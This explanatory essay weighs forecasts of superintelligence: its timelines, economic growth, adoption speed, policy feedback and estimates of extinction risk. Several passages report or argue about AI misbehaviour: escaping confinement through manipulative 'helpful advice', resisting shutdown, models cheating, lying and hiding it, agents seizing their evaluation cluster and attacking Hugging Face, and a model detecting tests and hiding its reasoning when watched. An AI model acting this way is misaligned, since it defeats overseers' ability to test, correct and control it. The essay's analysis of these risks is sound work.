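Forecasters can estimate a date for superintelligence by extending a measured trend and checking it against next year's models, but they have no comparable trend for what happens afterwards. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives odds for both. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027 and a 75% chance by 2045, so the middle half of his distribution covers 18 years.

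Alexander then asks how long it would take to get from AGI to an AI that, with its own laboratories and factories, could produce a century of technological progress in one year. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than two years and a 25% chance that it takes more than fifty. The middle half of his forecast now spans 48 years, on top of the uncertainty about when AGI arrives. He is also still forecasting what AI could do, not whether people would be better off.

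### Predicting a more capable mind

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was willing to estimate when greater-than-human intelligence would arrive, but not to describe what would follow. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival a singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had already run into "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future.

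To predict exactly what a smarter mind will do, a person would have to be able to think of it too. Anyone who could foresee a chess champion's every move could play as well as the champion. But as Eliezer Yudkowsky has pointed out, a spectator who can't foresee a single move can still expect the stronger player to win. A player rated 400 points above an opponent scores about 91% of the available points on average.

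The spectator does need to know what the player wants. Suppose the champion is playing a child and may be trying to lose, which he can do as reliably as he can win. His chance of winning is 91% if he is trying to win and 9% if he is trying to lose, so a spectator who thinks either aim equally likely should put it at 50%. A higher rating would make the champion more likely to get the result he wants, but the spectator's forecast would still be 50%.

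Vinge relied on an assumption about goals in his own predictions. He argued that nobody could safely keep a superhuman machine locked up and use its advice. A person whose jailers thought a million times more slowly than he did, he wrote, would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. This is a plausible forecast about a more capable mind, but it assumes that the machine wants to get out.

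Bostrom and Yudkowsky have both argued that a system with almost any ambitious goal would benefit from having more resources and from not being switched off, so people could foresee a conflict without knowing what the system ultimately wanted. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which sets out MIRI's version of this position, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that "the expected outcome is human extinction".

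The argument is strongest for a system that pursues an open-ended goal for years. A system whose goal is only to finish an assignment and then stop would have much less to gain from seizing a power grid. Nobody has shown which kind of system training will produce.

There is some evidence about the goals of today's models. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, lectured on it in Toronto in November 2026. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to hide it better. This evidence is a good basis for predicting that a more capable model would tamper with its own tests, but a much weaker one for predicting how it would treat people once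 nobody was scoring it.

How hard the consequences are to predict also depends on the kind of superintelligence. Vinge called a speed superintelligence "weakly superhuman", and people could guess much of what it would do. He doubted that speed alone would lead to anything more profound, and asked whether a dog's mind would reach any human insight if it ran for a thousand years. He thought the world after the singularity would depend on minds that were better, not just faster, and he could describe those only by analogy.

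### The lack of a precedent

When people can't work out what will happen, they often look at how similar cases turned out. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), who describes himself as a responsible sceptic about AI, begins his case by arguing that claims that the world is about to change beyond recognition have rarely come true, so people should start by doubting them.

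Some doubt about predictions of the long-run consequences is sensible, but how much depends on what we compare superintelligence to. If it is one more general-purpose technology, we can compare it to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change daily life. Vinge compared it to the rise of humans, who could solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. That has happened only once, so nobody can calculate a rate from it.

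Another approach is to check how well people have predicted distant events. Luke Muehlhauser looked for such records in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) and learned very little from them. He explains that many old forecasts are too vague to score. For example, one from 1964 expected automation to advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but it is unclear whether a chess program would count.

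More precise forecasts have other problems. In 1972 somebody predicted that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and the real figure was about 370. That may not show skill, because the forecaster may only have extended a trend line, and Muehlhauser found that most studies didn't include a simple method to compare the forecasts against. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and had little reason to try hard if nobody planned to check. The Good Judgment Project, the tournament that made superforecasters famous, avoided most of these faults, but most of its forecasts were for only one to six months ahead.

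The best direct evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked people in 1988 and 1997 for forecasts up to 25 years ahead. They forecast which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and, in 1997, which borders would change. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the forecasts after the last ones came due in 2022.

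The researchers used the Brier score, the square of the gap between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Someone who gives 90% to an event that occurs scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference small enough to be chance. Knowledge of the subject therefore helped with long-range forecasts about nuclear weapons but made no clear difference to those about borders. Errors also grew about 2.5 times faster for borders than for nuclear weapons as forecasts extended further into the future.

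Tetlock and colleagues list many weaknesses in their own study. It had only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They answered quickly, on a scale with no option between 0% and 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero. Only three countries on the list changed their nuclear status, and a single different event could have changed the conclusion. The specialists' advantage grew when the researchers recalculated the scores as if Iran had also acquired a bomb, and disappeared when they supposed a nuclear war had happened.

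The study's questions were also easier than those about superintelligence. The researchers chose borders and nuclear status because they change slowly, which gave forecasters "a sporting chance". The expected effects of superintelligence would be fast and unprecedented.

A more encouraging example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026, which Williams thinks has held up surprisingly well. That is a real success, but people noticed it partly because it turned out well. The scenario was also mainly about the progress of AI systems, which researchers can measure every few months.

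Long-run outcomes provide hardly any such feedback. Suppose one person thinks advanced AI brings a 1% risk of catastrophe every year and another thinks the risk is 0.1%. If the yearly risk stays at f, the chance of at least one catastrophe in T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. Over a century, this gives 63% for the first person and about 10% for the second. Ten years without a catastrophe would barely help anyone choose between these estimates, because it would have a 90% chance of happening if the first person were right and a 99% chance if the second were.

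### How much the economy could grow

Economists have modelled growth more carefully than most other consequences of AI, but their estimates differ widely. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, argued that the world economy might grow by 30% a year. At that rate it would double in under three years, compared with more than twenty at 3%. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over a decade.

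Davidson's argument has four steps.

1. New ideas let people produce more.
2. For most of history, higher output fed more people, who had more ideas, so growth sped up over the centuries.
3. As people in industrial countries became richer, they began to have fewer children, which broke the loop.
4. If AI can do all the work that people do, including research, extra output can pay for extra AI workers, and the loop starts again.

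This applies Good's feedback argument to an entire economy. As with software, growth speeds up only if the additional workers more than offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Acemoglu combined an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks with another that using it would be profitable for about 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. From early experiments with AI assistants, he estimated an average cost saving of 14.4% on those tasks. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives an overall cost saving of 0.66%.

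The two disagree much more about AI than about economics. Davidson asks what would happen if machines could replace people at everything, while Acemoglu asks what would happen if they helped with a twentieth of the work. Acemoglu's inputs would be far too low if AI could do most jobs by 2034, but Davidson's fourth step would never begin if AI stayed at the level of the assistants in those experiments.

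Charles Jones of Stanford accepts that AI may become extremely capable but expects weak links to hold growth back, much as the rest of a research project limits the gain from faster coding. Suppose making a product takes 100 hours of work and AI makes 95 of them instant. The other five remain, so the same workforce can make at most 20 times as much, however fast the AI becomes. If only 50 hours become instant, output can at most double. Even these gains require everyone who did the automated work to move to the remaining tasks.

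The table shows the limit for different shares of work, and how much growth a year it would take to reach that limit.

| Share of work that becomes instant | Greatest possible output | Growth a year, if reached in 10 years | Growth a year, if reached in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 1.05 times | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2 times | 7% | 2.3% |
| 95% | 20 times | 35% | 10.5% |
| 99% | 100 times | 58% | 17% |

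The first row uses Acemoglu's share of tasks. Even if AI did all of those tasks instantly, the economy would gain only about 5%, so that small share alone keeps his estimate low.

A bottleneck doesn't necessarily rule out explosive growth either. In the third row, the economy could grow faster than Davidson's 30% a year for a decade before reaching the limit. Jones's argument is stronger evidence that such growth would end than that it would never start. The limit also depends heavily on the last few tasks, because it rises fivefold between 95% and 99%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to what a superintelligence could do.

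Experiments may be among the last tasks to speed up. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that any intelligent system is limited by knowledge it can get only through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander responds to Pinker's wider complaint about treating intelligence as a quantity. He argues that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if the trend continues, some later model will be more intelligent than people. This supports the view that AI will surpass humans, but it doesn't show how much a very intelligent system could achieve before it had to wait for experimental results.

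In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander takes a similar limit seriously. People usually have to use one generation of technology widely before they learn enough to invent the next, so a hundred generations may not fit into a year, however clever the inventor is. He answers that the pace of technological progress has already risen by many orders of magnitude since 4000 BC. That makes another large increase possible, though the earlier one took six thousand years.

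### How quickly people would adopt it

Even a machine that could do most jobs would change the economy only as people put it to work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this to take decades (*AI as Normal Technology*, 2025). Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around them, which took about forty years. In fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous, organisations also have to establish that a system is safe before relying on it.

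Alexander replies that a capable AI could speed up its own adoption. A company that bought computers in 1985 needed technicians, security experts and special software. An AGI could do all of that work and also train the staff. He gives a 25% chance that less than three years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them, and a 50% chance that less than ten years will. For comparison, he says personal computers took about twenty years to spread through the workplace after they became invaluable for most jobs.

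This reply works well for delays caused by a shortage of skilled labour. It is weaker for delays caused by law or distrust, since a hospital regulator may refuse to move faster however good the software's advice is. Alexander agrees that regulation is a very strong argument, and it accounts for nearly all the probability he gives to gaps longer than ten years. But he points out that even Waymo's robotaxis were held up for only about five years, and that many jobs need no official approval.

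Some consequences can come before adoption. Alexander's median estimate is four years from AGI to AI that is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields, and ten years for adoption. He therefore thinks superhuman AI will probably exist before businesses have finished adopting AI of roughly human ability.

An AI system could also do serious damage from inside a laboratory. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents, they attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Christiano says the agents took over the cluster of computers that ran their evaluation, and that the episode unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would. He adds that they did not see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Slow adoption by ordinary companies would not have prevented the attack, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is better evidence about jobs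 and growth than about the worst outcomes.

If progress is fast, there may also be little time to correct mistakes. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that society would have to settle questions such as the rights of digital beings much faster than its institutions were designed to. Those institutions normally learn by trial and error, which takes time. Forecasting the consequences would then require predicting what governments would decide in a hurry, and no growth model predicts that.

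### Forecasts that people act on

Unlike a hurricane forecast, a forecast about AI can change the outcome it predicts, because people who read it may act differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster sees a 40% risk of disaster if governments do nothing and a 10% risk if they act. She thinks there is a 30% chance that they will act, so her overall figure is 31%. If she publishes it and the alarm raises the chance of action to 70%, the risk falls to 19%, so the figure that was correct before publication is now too high.

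A belief that superintelligence is close gives people a reason to slow down if they fear the technology, or to hurry if they fear that a rival will get it first. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the AI industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within an hour, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece critical of the president. Asked the next day whether the industry should slow down, Donald Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins".

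After Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that superintelligence was arriving, a congresswoman demanded a pause in advanced AI development, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Christiano told a Toronto audience that there was no evidence progress would slow in the next four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). If he is right, any slowdown before 2030 will probably have to be deliberate, and so will depend more on politics than on technical trends.

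In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests, after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that Astra then detected about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. OpenAI released the model even though the testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

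Forecasters can easily account for such a pause in a predicted date by adding a few weeks. Its effect on the outcome is much harder to estimate because it depends on what researchers do with the time. A year's delay might prevent a catastrophe if researchers used it to develop a reliable way to test models, but it might only postpone the catastrophe if they learned nothing.

Vinge doubted that people could stop superhuman AI. He thought each advance gave such a large competitive advantage that banning it would only ensure that someone else achieved it first. Rodriguez similarly expects pauses to be short, because every week a company waits, its rivals can win its customers and researchers. OpenAI's safety rules allow the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

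But the same companies have asked for help in slowing down together. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces a statement saying that industry and governments "may need the option to buy time". Its supporters include the heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. An enforceable agreement would remove much of the competitive pressure, but nobody knows whether one is achievable. Vinge compared people to someone who sets off an avalanche and can still influence where it starts. *Is This the Singularity?*, a 2026 essay on his prediction, also concludes that the result depends on choices people make now.

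A forecaster can partly avoid this problem by giving separate figures for separate policies. Christiano, for example, puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. But predicting what will happen still requires predicting which policy governments will choose.

### How far apart the estimates are

Many AI researchers think superhuman AI could turn out either extremely well or extremely badly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which 68% of respondents thought good results were more likely than bad ones. Almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad results such as human extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance of extremely good ones. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of all respondents gave at least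 a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median expert put it at 3%. The superforecasters had earned their reputation mostly on questions about the next few months. The commentary *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* suggests that long-range tournament forecasts are closer to opinion polls than to predictions. That seems fair for this question, since neither group had a record of similar forecasts.

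Several prominent researchers give figures more than a hundred times higher than the superforecasters'. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he says this figure reflects several unresolved, fundamental debates about AI and is not meant to be precise. *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (Garton Ash, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won a Nobel Prize, has also said 50%, "because I haven't got a clue how to estimate the real number". On another occasion Hinton suggested 10% within twenty years.

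Ignorance alone does not justify a 50% probability of extinction, because the figure depends on how the possible outcomes are divided. Splitting the odds equally between extinction and survival gives extinction 50%, but if survival is divided into survival under AI rule and survival in freedom, an equal split among the three outcomes gives extinction 33%.

Irving has more to base a forecast on, because he considers AI's capacities, its motivations and what people will do about them. Suppose that everyone dies only if AI becomes able to kill everyone, acquires a motive to do so, and people fail to stop it. If a forecaster gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the risk of extinction is 51%. If each step has a 30% chance, the risk is less than 3%. Two people who are both uncertain about every step can therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of about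 nineteen. The estimate also depends on how the forecaster breaks up the problem. If *survival* requires three things to go right and each has an 80% chance, the risk of extinction is 49%.

The Forecasting Research Institute also tested whether discussion would bring people's forecasts closer together. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 who were sceptical, and had them read, debate and revise their forecasts over about eight weeks. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the concerned group finished with a median forecast of about a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics with about 0.1%. Both medians were close to where they had started.

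The gap was far smaller when the question covered the next thousand years. The concerned group gave about a 40% chance that AI would lead to a very bad outcome, and the sceptics about 30%. The two groups therefore disagreed more about how soon AI could become so powerful than about whether it might eventually be dangerous. Twenty-two people are too few to represent everyone in the debate, but the pattern fits Williams's view that the best sceptical arguments are about speed and scale. They are reasons to expect superintelligence to arrive more slowly, and to be more uneven and less powerful, than enthusiasts think, but not reasons to doubt that AI is heading towards it.

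Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that AI is much more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, because a system that could help design a deadly virus could also help design a universal vaccine. Any forecast should include such benefits, and the article is right that warnings often leave them out. But the comparison works only if defence keeps pace with attack. A virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and delivered to billions of people.

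Irving expects the main disagreements to last until it is too late to change course, and concludes that AI development should pause now. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a pause, because it would also delay vaccines and other benefits, so people would die who might have lived. His case is stronger if the extra time would help researchers make AI safer, since people can resume development after a pause but can't reverse extinction. Williams has not reached the same conclusion about timing, but he thinks sceptics have to accept that the alarmed side may be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.
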